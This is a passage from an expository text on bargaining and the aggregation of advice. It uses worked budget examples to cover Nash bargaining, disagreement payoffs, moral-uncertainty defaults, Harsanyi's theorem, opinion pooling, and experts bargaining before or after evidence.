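Suppose all three advisors become keener on the programme, and their ideal points rise by 10, to 30, 70 and 100. The decision maker's best point is still 40. The effect of this shared bias depends on how the decision maker has set the disagreement payoffs.

| Disagreement | Outcome before | Outcome after |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs fixed at 0, 0 and 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Payoffs fixed at 50, 0 and 0 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
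| Fallback action of 0 | 26.7 | 40 |
| Fallback action of 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the disagreement payoffs are fixed, raising every ideal point by 10 raises the outcome by exactly 10. Payoffs depend only on distances, so the shift is equivalent to relabelling the scale. The rule therefore passes the whole bias on to the decision maker, as a weighted average of the proposals would.

With a fallback of 0, the outcome rises by 13.3, which is more than the bias. The low fallback doesn't hold the advisors back, because the more they want the programme, the worse they find the fallback. A's disagreement payoff drops from 80 to 70, and A will now accept anything up to 60 instead of 40.

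A larger response to the bias isn't necessarily worse for the decision maker. Here the low fallback had kept the outcome below the 40 that the decision maker wanted, and the bias raises it to exactly 40. If the shift were 20 instead of 10, the outcome would be 53.3, which is no better for the decision maker than 26.7.

With a fallback of 50, the bias has no effect unless even A wants more than 50. But useful advice has no effect either, since the budget would still be 50 if the advisors had asked for more because they had learned that the programme works.

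### When the advisors can choose their threats

Nobody could change the disagreement payoffs in these examples. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his theory to situations where the parties can. As Treutlein explains the model, each party first announces a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. The threats determine the disagreement payoffs, and the Nash rule then determines the agreement. In equilibrium, neither party could get a better agreement by announcing a different threat.

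An example of Treutlein's shows how much the choice of disagreement payoffs can matter. If two parties act in their own interests, each gets 3. With those as the disagreement payoffs, the Nash rule gives each party 4. But one party can also take a harmful action that would reduce its own payoff from 3 to 2 and the other's from 3 to −3. If it threatens to take that action, the agreement gives it 4.75 and the other party only 2.5, which is less than the 3 the other party would have had without bargaining.

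A department head could do something similar by threatening to withhold staff or data from a programme run by the others. With more than two advisors, groups can also make joint threats. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* models this by having every set of players choose a joint threat before a settlement rule determines the outcome.

Treutlein has two objections to using threats in this way. The threatening party must be able to commit to an action it would not want to carry out. And rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion, in which case the threat shouldn't be the baseline for measuring gains. Fixed disagreement payoffs address the second objection. If the payoffs for A, B and C are fixed at 50, 0 and 0, A gains nothing by threatening C, because the threat doesn't change those payoffs.

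### What the decision maker can control

A decision maker who calculates the outcome, instead of leaving the advisors to negotiate, can choose the disagreement payoffs directly. In the example, this lets them reach every efficient outcome. Raising A's disagreement payoff lowers the outcome from 60 to as little as 20, and raising C's moves it up towards 90. Setting C's to 50 gives an outcome of 71.4. No choice of disagreement payoffs produces an outcome below 20 or above 90.

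If the advisors actually negotiate, the fallback action may be the only thing the decision maker can choose. Any fallback from 20 to 90 becomes the outcome, so a decision maker who knew that 40 was best could set the fallback at 40 and ignore the advice. If the fallback is outside that range, the advisors can agree on a different action. For example, they settle on 86.7 when the fallback is 100.

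The decision maker can also join the bargaining as a fourth party with a veto, which is particularly useful when the advisors share a bias. Suppose A's ideal point is 50, so that the advisors want 50, 60 and 90, and the fallback is 40. All three want to spend more than the fallback, and on their own they would agree on 53.3. A decision maker whose ideal point is 40 would veto that, and the outcome would stay at 40.

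A veto guarantees the decision maker at least their payoff from the fallback, but joining the bargaining as a full member can help them more. With the original ideal points and all four disagreement payoffs at 0, their joining moves the outcome from 60 to 53.3. If their own disagreement payoff is 50 or more, the outcome is 40. However, to join in this way they need to know their own payoffs from the options, which may be what they wanted advice about. Vetoing an outcome that is clearly worse than the fallback requires much less knowledge.

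### The dispute over defaults

Sometimes there is no natural fallback, so someone has to invent one. Philosophers face this problem when they apply bargaining to moral uncertainty, where someone isn't sure which moral theory is right. They treat each theory as a bargainer, with a bargaining weight equal to the person's confidence in it. No actual negotiation takes place, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the task is just to find a disagreement point, or default, that makes the method give sensible advice.

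There are several ways to set the disagreement payoffs. In the budget example, they lead to quite different outcomes, even though the advisors and their other payoffs stay the same.

| Default | Disagreement payoffs (A, B, C) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Each advisor's worst available outcome | 20, 40, 10 | 60 |
| Each advisor's worst efficient outcome | 30, 60, 30 | 60 |
| No money is spent | 80, 40, 10 | 26.7 |
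| A randomly chosen advisor decides | 63.3, 76.7, 66.7 | 56.7 |

The first row is one way to give each party a guaranteed minimum, the payoff it can be sure of whatever the others do. An advisor with no power to act alone can be sure only of its worst available outcome. This choice is less neutral than it sounds, because it measures every gain against the case where the others do their worst.

It also makes the result depend on options that nobody wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a theory that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has applications for cash transfers to poor people, a campaign for veganism and a project to eradicate a disease that affects humans and some animals. A fourth application proposes injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research, which is terrible according to the first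 theory and worthless according to the second. If Abdullah gives the theories equal weight and leaves out the fourth application, the Nash rule selects the disease project. If he includes it, the first theory's minimum falls from 10 to −50, and the rule selects the cash transfers. Anyone who can add a terrible proposal to the list can therefore change the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using only the efficient options to set the default, which solves this particular problem.

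Treutlein proposes a guaranteed minimum that rules out threats. It is the best payoff a party can get if the others choose the response that is worst for that party, out of those that are efficient for some group they might form. In the budget example, this gives the same payoffs as the second row.

If the default is doing nothing, which seems the most natural choice, the Nash rule can pick the option favoured by a theory that the person hardly believes. Suppose someone is 99% confident in one theory and 1% confident in another, and must choose between options A and B. The first theory scores A at 101, B at 100 and the default at 0. The second scores B at 1, and both A and the default at 0. The Nash rule then chooses B, because both options beat the default by at least 100 on the first theory, but only B beats it on the second. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition for this,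 and say it is unclear how often real cases meet it.

The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one method that adds up the theories' payoffs, weighted by confidence in each theory. The published version calls the comparison an open question.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a different default for decisions about money. Each theory gets a share of the budget in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and spends that share as it likes unless a deal would be better for all. In one case, Jane is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills and one that favours local soup kitchens. Neither has anything to offer the other, so she splits her donation. In another case, one theory favours funding fertility treatment and the other favours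 funding contraception. If the donation were split, the two halves would cancel out and each theory would get 0. Both put some value on malaria nets, so they agree to spend everything on nets and each gets 3.

The soup kitchen case is gridlock again, since the split is already efficient. Kaczmarek and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they think people in Jane's position should split their money, but it means that bargaining changes little. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a "moral parliament" tool that uses the same default to divide money among charitable projects, and found that Nash bargaining gave results very similar to letting each worldview spend its own share. *Metanormative Methods* reports that bargains happen "somewhat rarely" in the tool. Two worldviews with equal budgets and different favourites will pool their money only if there is a project that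 each considers more than half as good as its favourite, since a worldview that rated the project lower would do better by keeping its own half.

The random default in the last row of the table leaves even less room for agreement. If each advisor has a one-in-three chance of deciding alone, A will accept nothing above 56.7 and C will accept nothing below it, so the only possible agreement is 56.7, which is also the plain average of the three proposals.

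## Weighted averages of proposals and of payoffs

Instead of using bargaining, a decision maker can give each advisor a weight. The decision maker can then either take the weighted average of the proposals or choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of the advisors' payoffs.

The two methods often disagree, even when the advisors report honestly.

| Weights (A, B, C) | Average of the proposals | Outcome with the highest weighted payoff |
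|---|---|---|
| Equal | 56.7 | 60 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 48.6 | 60 |
| 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 46.4 | 20 |

A small change in the weights moves the weighted average slightly. The number with the highest weighted payoff stays at 60 until A holds more than half the weight and then jumps to 20, as the result of the middle-proposal rule does. Each advisor loses one point for each unit of distance, so between 20 and 60 a higher number hurts A and helps B and C at a constant rate. The weighted payoff is therefore highest at the end that the side with more weight prefers.

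The two methods agree if each advisor's payoff falls with the squared distance between the outcome and their proposal. The best outcome *x* then minimizes the weighted sum of the squared distances (*x* − *p*ᵢ)², where *p*ᵢ is advisor *i*'s proposal. Setting the derivative to zero gives *x* = *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, the weighted average of the proposals.

### The limits of averaging proposals

No weights can take the average outside the range of the proposals. Let *m* be the lowest proposal. Since every proposal is at least *m*, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one,

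*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ ≥ *w*₁*m* + … + *w*ₙ*m* = *m*.

The same argument works for the highest proposal, so in the example the average must lie between 20 and 90. If each proposal is a budget with several lines, the average must lie in the convex hull of the proposals, which is a stricter limit than the range on each line. For example, if every advisor proposes at least as much for roads as for schools, then roads also get at least as much as schools in every weighted average.

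A shared bias passes through in full. If every proposal shifts by *b*, the new average is

*w*₁(*p*₁ + *b*) + … + *w*ₙ(*p*ₙ + *b*) = (*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ) + *b*,

whatever the weights. A decision maker who knew *b* could subtract it, but the proposals don't reveal it, because the shift leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Adding a proposal without the bias does help. If the decision maker includes their own rough estimate with a weight of 0.25, only three quarters of the advisors' shared bias gets through.

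If the decision maker's best point lies within the range of the proposals, the right weights can produce it. Half the weight on A and half on B gives 40, the best point here, and so does 5/7 on A and 2/7 on C. But the decision maker can't work out these weights from the proposals alone. Past decisions could help, if their results later showed what the best number had been and the advisors' biases have not changed since.

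### When errors cancel

Averaging proposals also averages their errors. A's proposal is 20 too low, B's is 20 too high and C's is 50 too high, so their equally weighted average is 16.7 too high.

Averaging is most useful when the advisors' errors are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another. Suppose the advisors all want what the decision maker wants but misjudge it, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 30 and no shared bias. An equal average of *n* advisors then has a typical error of 30/√*n*, which is 17.3 for three advisors and 10 for nine. A shared bias of 10 raises these figures to 20 and 14.1, and the typical error never falls below 10, however many advisors there are. Even without a shared bias, the typical error stays above 21.2 if the correlation between any two advisors' errors is 0.5.

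Equal weights can also be worse than listening to one good advisor. If two advisors have independent errors of typical size 10 and 30, their equal average has a typical error of 15.8. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which are inversely proportional to the squares of those errors, bring it down to 9.5.

Differences in objectives don't cancel in the same way, because there is no reason for the advisors' ideal points to scatter evenly around the decision maker's.

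### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up payoffs comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It uses expected utility theory, which ranks lotteries by their average payoff. Harsanyi assumed that

- each individual's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory;
- the group's preferences obey them too;
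- if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

By the theorem, the group's payoff from any outcome must then be a constant plus a weighted sum of the individuals' payoffs. All the weights can be positive if the group also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one, as *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) explains.

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024), but several people have since given correct ones. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) offers one that needs almost no mathematics.

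1. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Give a banana a payoff of 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's scale. Ann's payoff from an apple is *a*, and Bob's from a strawberry is *s*. On the group's scale, two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts 0.
2. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so both are indifferent, and the group must be too.
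3. The group values each toss at the average of its two outcomes. The apple and strawberry together must therefore be worth as much as the apple with a coconut plus the strawberry with a coconut.
4. When Bob gets a coconut anyway, the group's ranking follows Ann's. The apple with a coconut is therefore worth *wa*, where *w* is the group's value for Ann getting a banana and Bob a coconut. Likewise, the strawberry with a coconut is worth *vs*, where *v* is the value when Bob gets the banana. The apple and strawberry together are worth *wa* + *vs*, which is a weighted sum.

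Critics of the theorem should look at the second step, which requires the group not to care whether Ann and Bob are lucky together or one at a time.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the group only slightly violates the condition about unanimous preferences, its payoff is still close to a weighted sum. Differences in belief are a more serious problem, because the theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) report that the theorem does not extend well to people who form their own probabilities.

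A decision maker with their own objective may also have good reason to reject the third assumption. Suppose the choice is between 40 for certain and a coin toss between 20 and 60. On average, A and B each get 80 from either option and C gets 50, so all three advisors are indifferent. A decision maker whose best point is 40 gets 100 from the certain option and 80 from the coin toss. Their payoff is therefore not a weighted sum of the advisors' payoffs, and the theorem gives them no reason to maximise one. The theorem applies better to someone whose job is to serve the advisors, such as an arbitrator.

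The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a regulator must decide whether a monopolist may charge students and adults different prices. Separate prices give students a benefit of $10,000 and adults $61,250. A single price gives students $2,500 and adults $80,000, which is a larger total. But Peitler and Schlag prefer to measure each group's benefit as a share of the most it could get. On that scale, the groups get 0.25 each from separate prices, and about 0.06 and 0.33 from the single price. If the groups are equally large, separate prices then have the higher weighted average.

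### Weighted sums and bargaining outcomes

Treutlein noted that every efficient outcome, including any reached by bargaining, maximizes a weighted sum of the advisors' payoffs for some choice of weights. If an outcome is efficient, no combination of payoffs that would be better for every advisor is feasible. Because the feasible set is convex, a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two advisors) separates it from those better combinations, and its slope gives the weights.

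Fixed weights could therefore support any efficient outcome that the Nash rule can reach. The Nash rule differs in how it chooses the weights. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules as ways of putting everyone's payoffs on a common scale before adding them up, where each person's scale may depend on everyone else's payoffs.

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant 2022) sets out the inputs each method needs. A weighted sum needs a weight for each person and a scale for their payoffs. It doesn't need a zero point, because adding a constant to someone's payoffs raises every total equally. A rule that maximises the smallest gain needs a zero point and a scale, but no weights. The Nash rule needs weights and a zero point, which here is the disagreement payoff. The rule itself determines the scale, which makes everyone's gain equal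 at the chosen outcome.

This matters because the scale is usually the hardest of the three to justify. If it is badly chosen, someone who reports a huge payoff from every cookie can dominate a sum. Under a rule that protects whoever gains least, someone who can never gain more than a tiny amount can do the same. The Nash rule avoids both problems, but it needs a disagreement point, which may also be disputed.

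The supporting weights may leave the Nash outcome tied with others, as they did with all three advisors. The same happens with only A and C, whose Nash outcome is 30 when their disagreement payoffs are 50 and 0. Their payoffs add up to 130 at every outcome from 20 to 90, so equal weights support all of these outcomes equally well. No weights make the weighted sum highest at 30 alone, because it is highest at 20 if A's weight rises to 0.51 and at 90 if C's does.

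With squared-distance payoffs, by contrast, weights of 6/7 for A and 1/7 for C give exactly 30. The earlier tie arises because the advisors trade payoffs at a constant rate. This also happens whenever they can pay each other in money they value equally. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* notes that if they have enough money to do this freely, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both maximise the total gain and split it equally. Adding up payoffs also maximises the total, but doesn't determine the split.

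When the list of options is short, there may be no fixed weights for which the Nash outcome maximizes the weighted average of payoffs. Suppose two advisors have disagreement payoffs of 0, and the only options give them (10, 0), (4, 4) or (0, 10), with no lotteries. The Nash rule picks (4, 4). A weighted average never does, because it scores (4, 4) at 4 and scores the favourite option of whichever advisor has at least half the weight at 5 or more.

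### The conflict with expected utility theory

The Nash rule sets its weights separately for each problem, so it doesn't behave like a single person with stable preferences. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's theorem requires the same weights in every situation.

Peitler and Schlag prove that no group ranking that obeys expected utility theory can always agree with the Nash rule, or with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. They describe the conflict as well known, and trace it to work by Peter Diamond, Harsanyi and others. A and C can illustrate the proof. If each has a disagreement payoff of 30, which is what each gets at the other's ideal point, both rules choose 55, where each gains 35. A coin toss between 20 and 90 also gives each an average gain of 35, so a ranking that agrees with either rule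 must put the toss level with 55 and above both 20 and 90. But under expected utility theory, the toss's value is the average of the values of 20 and 90, so it can't be higher than both.

The two rules violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if one lottery is better than another, mixing each with the same chance of a third lottery doesn't change which is better. The axiom is different from Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

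An example from Epstein and Segal shows how breaking this axiom can leave everyone worse off. Two people must share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. The first unit of money a person gets is worth 2 and the second is worth 1. The plan with the largest product of expected payoffs is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. After the toss, this plan gives the winner 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. Giving all the money to the loser would yield 10 and 3, a product of 30, so a group that applies the rule again will abandon its plan. If both people foresee this, each expects only 6.5 before the toss.

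A group that maximises the unweighted sum of payoffs has no reason to switch, because the plan gives a total of 14 and the alternative gives 13. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, derives adding up payoffs from a related requirement called linearity, which means that a rule gives the same expected payoffs whether the group settles before or after an uncertainty resolves. Any rule that is both linear and Pareto-optimal must be utilitarian.

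### Fair lotteries and fair splits

Diamond thought that the independence axiom was the wrong standard for a group. In his example, a government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. If the government weights their payoffs equally, it must be indifferent between giving the good to the first person and tossing a coin. Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives both a chance. Similarly, no weighted sum of A's and C's payoffs can rank a split of 55 above both 20 and 90, although 55 is the obvious compromise.

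Courts have sometimes agreed with Diamond. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the crew should have chosen the victims by lot. Epstein and Segal add that lotteries leave less room for corruption and prejudice.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 with two objections. If a coin toss is fairer than choosing the winner, it should also be fairer to toss again after the first toss has produced a winner, and so on for ever. He also asked why an official lottery would be any fairer when people already get their talents and luck at random.

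Epstein and Segal answer the first objection by arguing that the loser has already had an equal chance, which a fair rule should take into account. In the health example, the group can add to each person's payoff what that person would have got if the coin had landed the other way, and then multiply the two sums. The original plan now scores (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196, and giving the loser all the money scores (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180, so the group keeps to its plan. Epstein and Segal answer the second objection by arguing that a lottery helps only when the two options are equally good for the group, which may no longer be true if a natural chance event has already acted as a coin toss.

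This keeps the group from breaking its own plans, but the group has to record the chances each person has had and decide when the record begins. Epstein and Segal's theory gives no rule for choosing that date. A department that lost last year's budget lottery could reasonably ask for that lottery to count this year, and another could ask for the record to go back ten years.

Epstein and Segal also work out what could replace the weighted sum. They drop the independence axiom, but require that if two lotteries are equally good, a one-third chance of the first and two-thirds of the second is as good as the reverse. They also require that if people disagree about which of the two is better, a fair coin toss between them is better than either. The group's payoff must then be a quadratic function of the individuals' payoffs. The product of people's gains is such a function for two people but not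 for three, because it then multiplies three payoffs together, so this defence of fair lotteries does not fully carry over to the Nash rule.

Peitler and Schlag prefer to keep expected utility theory and change the bargaining rule. Their rule measures each person's gain as a fraction of the most that person could gain, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does, but picks the acceptable outcome with the highest total of these fractions. The scale for each person's gain depends on which outcomes are available, but for any given set of outcomes the group's ranking obeys expected utility theory.

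In the budget example, this rule has the same jumps as other sums. With disagreement payoffs of 0 for B and C, the rule picks 60 when A's disagreement payoff is 58 and 20 when that payoff is 59. The same change moves the Nash outcome only from 34.3 to 33.6. A decision maker who is unsure of the disagreement payoffs may therefore prefer the Nash rule, even if it violates the independence axiom.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) provides some evidence about which approach people find more natural. Participants chose what they thought was the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three groups. In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by the following amounts.

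| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum is highest for the second proposal, and the product is highest for the third. When the two methods gave different answers, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the highest product. But participants were asked for a compromise, which may have steered them towards that proposal, and the methods gave different answers in only about 17% of the scenarios that Moore and colleagues generated at random from the full range of values.

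## Bargaining between experts who hold different beliefs

In the literature, "experts" usually means advisors who share a goal but disagree about the facts. More data may not settle their disagreement. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021), in *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, give the example of research on whether the death penalty deters murder. The data are fairly good, but statistical models that differ only in plausible assumptions imply anything from 20 lives saved per execution to 60 lives lost.

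A decision maker can combine the experts' probabilities into one and act on it, or let the experts bargain over the action. Both methods produce a compromise, but new evidence can affect the two compromises very differently.

### Two ways to pool probabilities

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The linear pool is the weighted average of their probabilities, which is 50% with equal weights.

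The geometric pool multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them, and uses the weights as powers:

*p*₁^(*w*₁) × … × *p*ₙ^(*w*ₙ).

Geometric pooling takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each possibility, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one. With equal weights, the epidemiologists' geometric mean for eradication is the cube root of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.438. Their geometric mean for no eradication is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.458. The pooled probability of eradication is therefore 0.438/(0.438 + 0.458), or about 49%.

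The two pools differ more once evidence arrives. Suppose one expert gives a drug a 20% chance of working and another gives it an 80% chance. A trial then produces a result that is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies their odds by four. The first expert's odds rise from 1/4 to 1, a probability of 50%, and the second's rise from 4 to 16, a probability of 94.1%.

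| Order | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update | 80% | 80% |
| Update first, then pool | 72.1% | 80% |

The geometric pool commutes with updating, which means that pooling the experts' beliefs and then updating gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. Every expert multiplies their odds by the same number and the weights sum to one, so the pooled odds are multiplied by that number too. Albert Madansky proved that a linear pool with fixed weights always commutes with updating only if it gives one expert all the weight.

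Howard Raiffa found that the linear pool does commute with updating if each expert's weight is multiplied by the probability that the expert assigned to the evidence beforehand. Suppose the trial result had a probability of 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it doesn't. The first expert then gave the result a probability of 0.32 and the second gave it 0.68. With these as the new weights, the average of 50% and 94.1% is 80%, the same result as averaging first and then updating.

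Elkin and Pettigrew think this change of weights is reasonable, because an expert who predicted the evidence better has earned more influence. So they don't consider the linear pool's failure to commute when the weights are fixed a serious fault.

The geometric pool has its own problems. One is that its result can depend on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain a chance of 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. Pooling over rain and no rain gives a 50% chance of no rain. Pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain gives about 51%, although the forecasters agree on 50%. Another problem is that if any expert gives a possibility zero probability, the pool does too, whatever the other experts think.

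### Two experts and a coin toss

Weerahandi and Zidek apply the Nash bargaining rule to two statisticians who must agree on an estimate of an unknown number. Their beliefs about the number are bell curves (normal distributions) with different centres, each with a variance of 1. An estimate is worth something only if it is almost exactly right, so each statistician's expected payoff is proportional to the height of their curve at the estimate. If they don't agree, they take no action and get nothing.

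The Nash rule picks the midpoint if the centres are at most 2 apart. If they are further apart, it picks one of two points, one on each side of the midpoint, with equal probability.

The threshold is 2 standard deviations because of the shape of the bell curve. Within one standard deviation of its centre, the curve bends downwards, so choosing a single estimate for sure is better than tossing a coin between two points on either side of it. Further out, the curve bends upwards and the coin toss is better. When the centres are 2 standard deviations apart, the midpoint is one standard deviation from both, which is where the bend changes direction.

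For example, if the centres are 48.5 and 51.5, the coin toss is between about 48.54 and 51.46. Each statistician expects about 51% of the highest possible payoff from the coin toss, compared with 32% from the midpoint.

In the earlier example, where the statisticians' best estimates are 0 and 100, the geometric pool is a bell curve centred on 50, so choosing its peak gives an answer that neither statistician supports. The linear pool has two equally high peaks, near 0 and 100, and either can be chosen.

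A decision maker who accepts the linear pool and cares only about the right answer gains nothing by tossing a coin to decide between 0 and 100 instead of picking one. The case for a coin toss also depends on the payoffs. If the loss were the squared error, both statisticians would prefer a guaranteed 50 to the coin toss.

A coin toss can also make the decision worse. Suppose two experts have to accept or reject a hypothesis, and each gets 1 if their joint decision is right and 0 if it is wrong or they can't agree. One gives the hypothesis a probability of 90% and the other gives it 30%. The linear pool is 60%, so a decision maker who relies on it accepts the hypothesis. Under the Nash rule, the experts accept it with a probability of about 81% and otherwise reject it. If the true chance is 60%, this lottery is right only 56% of the time.

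Weerahandi and Zidek suggest that people who dislike lotteries could keep collecting data until the rule gives a definite answer. The rule accepts the hypothesis outright when the average of the experts' odds against it is at most 1. Here the odds against are 1/9 and 7/3, which average 1.22. Evidence that halved both odds would lower the average to 0.61, and no lottery would be needed.

### A planner who listens to pessimists

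Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo study experts who have the same payoffs but different beliefs, and who must choose a treatment or keep the status quo. They show that a single planner whose belief was a weighted average of the experts' beliefs would choose the Nash outcome. Each expert's weight is inversely proportional to their expected gain from the chosen treatment, as in the general case.

Suppose the experts settle on a treatment that gains 80 points over the status quo if a drug works and loses 20 if it doesn't. A sceptic who gives the drug a 30% chance of working expects to gain 10 points, and an optimist who gives it 60% expects to gain 40. Because the sceptic expects only a quarter of the optimist's gain, the sceptic gets four times the weight, and the planner's belief is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60%, or 36%. The plain average would be 45%.

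Experts who are pessimistic about a change therefore have the most influence, which makes the group cautious. This may be useful if the pessimists are well informed, but the rule gives them extra weight even when they are not.

### Bargaining before or after the evidence

The experts can bargain before a study over a rule that states which treatment to use after each possible result, or they can wait for the result and then bargain over the treatment. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo use an example with two new treatments to show how different the outcomes can be.

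Only one of the two treatments is right. It brings a benefit of 1, while the other does harm of 2 and the status quo gives 0. Expert 1 is 80% confident that treatment 1 is right, and expert 2 is 80% confident that treatment 2 is right.

Without evidence, expert 1 expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from treatment 1, but expert 2 expects 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4. Expert 2 refuses treatment 1, expert 1 refuses treatment 2, and the status quo remains.

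We can express how strong the evidence must be to change this as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if treatment 1 is right than if treatment 2 is.

1. Suppose the experts bargain beforehand. Their positions mirror each other, so they have equal weights and the planner starts with a belief of 50%. The possible harm is twice the benefit, so the planner adopts treatment 1 when the odds in its favour are above 2. Starting from even odds, this requires a likelihood ratio above 2.
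2. Suppose they bargain afterwards. Treatment 1 then needs the consent of expert 2, whose odds in its favour start at 1/4. To bring these odds above 2, the likelihood ratio must be above 8.

When the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, the experts adopt treatment 1 if they agreed on a rule before seeing it, but keep the status quo if they bargain afterward. Averaging their updated beliefs also leads to treatment 1. Expert 1's probability rises to 94.1% and expert 2's to 50%, so the linear pool is 72.1%, above the required two thirds.

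The next table gives the likelihood ratio that each method requires as the experts become more confident.

| Method | 80% confident | 90% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain beforehand over a rule | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take the linear pool, then update it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Update, then take the linear pool | 2.8 | 5.0 | never moves |
| Take the geometric pool, in either order | 2 | 2 | undefined |
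| Bargain afterwards | 8 | 18 | never moves |

Dogmatic experts who are certain of opposite things never change their minds, so if they bargain after updating, they stay at the status quo however strong the evidence is. Averaging their updated beliefs doesn't help, because the average stays at 50%. Averaging their beliefs first and then updating works, because a planner who starts at 50% can still learn. The geometric pool is undefined because each expert gives zero probability to what the other believes.

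### Worse in every state

Suppose the evidence is a series of independent observations, each pointing to the right treatment 80% of the time. The table shows the average payoff from each procedure when the experts are 80% confident. The figures are the same whichever treatment is right.

| Observations | Bargain beforehand | Bargain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
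| 4 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Bargaining after a single observation always ends in the status quo, because the likelihood ratio is only 4. Agreeing beforehand to follow the observation gives an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in both states. Agreeing beforehand is better in both states, so even someone unsure which expert to believe should prefer it.

More data can also make bargaining after the data are seen less effective. Two observations either cancel out or agree, and when they agree the likelihood ratio is 16, which is enough to convince both experts. With three observations, a two-to-one split gives a ratio of only 4, which is not enough, so the experts keep the status quo. Under a rule agreed before seeing the data, they would choose the option favoured by most of the observations.

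Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that these losses occur with any number of experts who disagree about which of two states is true, when the evidence is informative and there is a smooth range of treatments to choose from. Experts who bargain after seeing the evidence respond too little to strong evidence, and some other rule does better in both states.

The proof uses a standard result in statistics. If a rule is such that no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in one, it must be the best choice for someone who starts with a single belief and updates it by Bayes' rule. An agreement made before the evidence arrives fits this description because the planner gives more weight to experts who predicted the evidence better, as Raiffa's formula does. When experts bargain after the evidence arrives, their weights depend on how much each still expects to gain. An expert who has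 just made a bad prediction may still expect little from the change, and so have the most weight.

The result is weaker with more than two states. If two experts disagree enough about what the evidence is likely to show, then under some technical conditions there is a rule that both would have preferred beforehand. The proofs also assume that the experts have the same payoffs. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo suspect that under-reaction also occurs when objectives differ, but have not proved it.

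### Agreement as a bet

Two experts who can't agree on a treatment can still agree on a rule that uses the evidence to choose one, because each expects the evidence to support their own view. In the example with one observation, expert 1 thinks there is a 68% chance that it will favour treatment 1, and expert 2 thinks there is a 68% chance that it will favour treatment 2.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a simpler bet. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a payoff of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but if they agree that Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects a payoff of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it equally.

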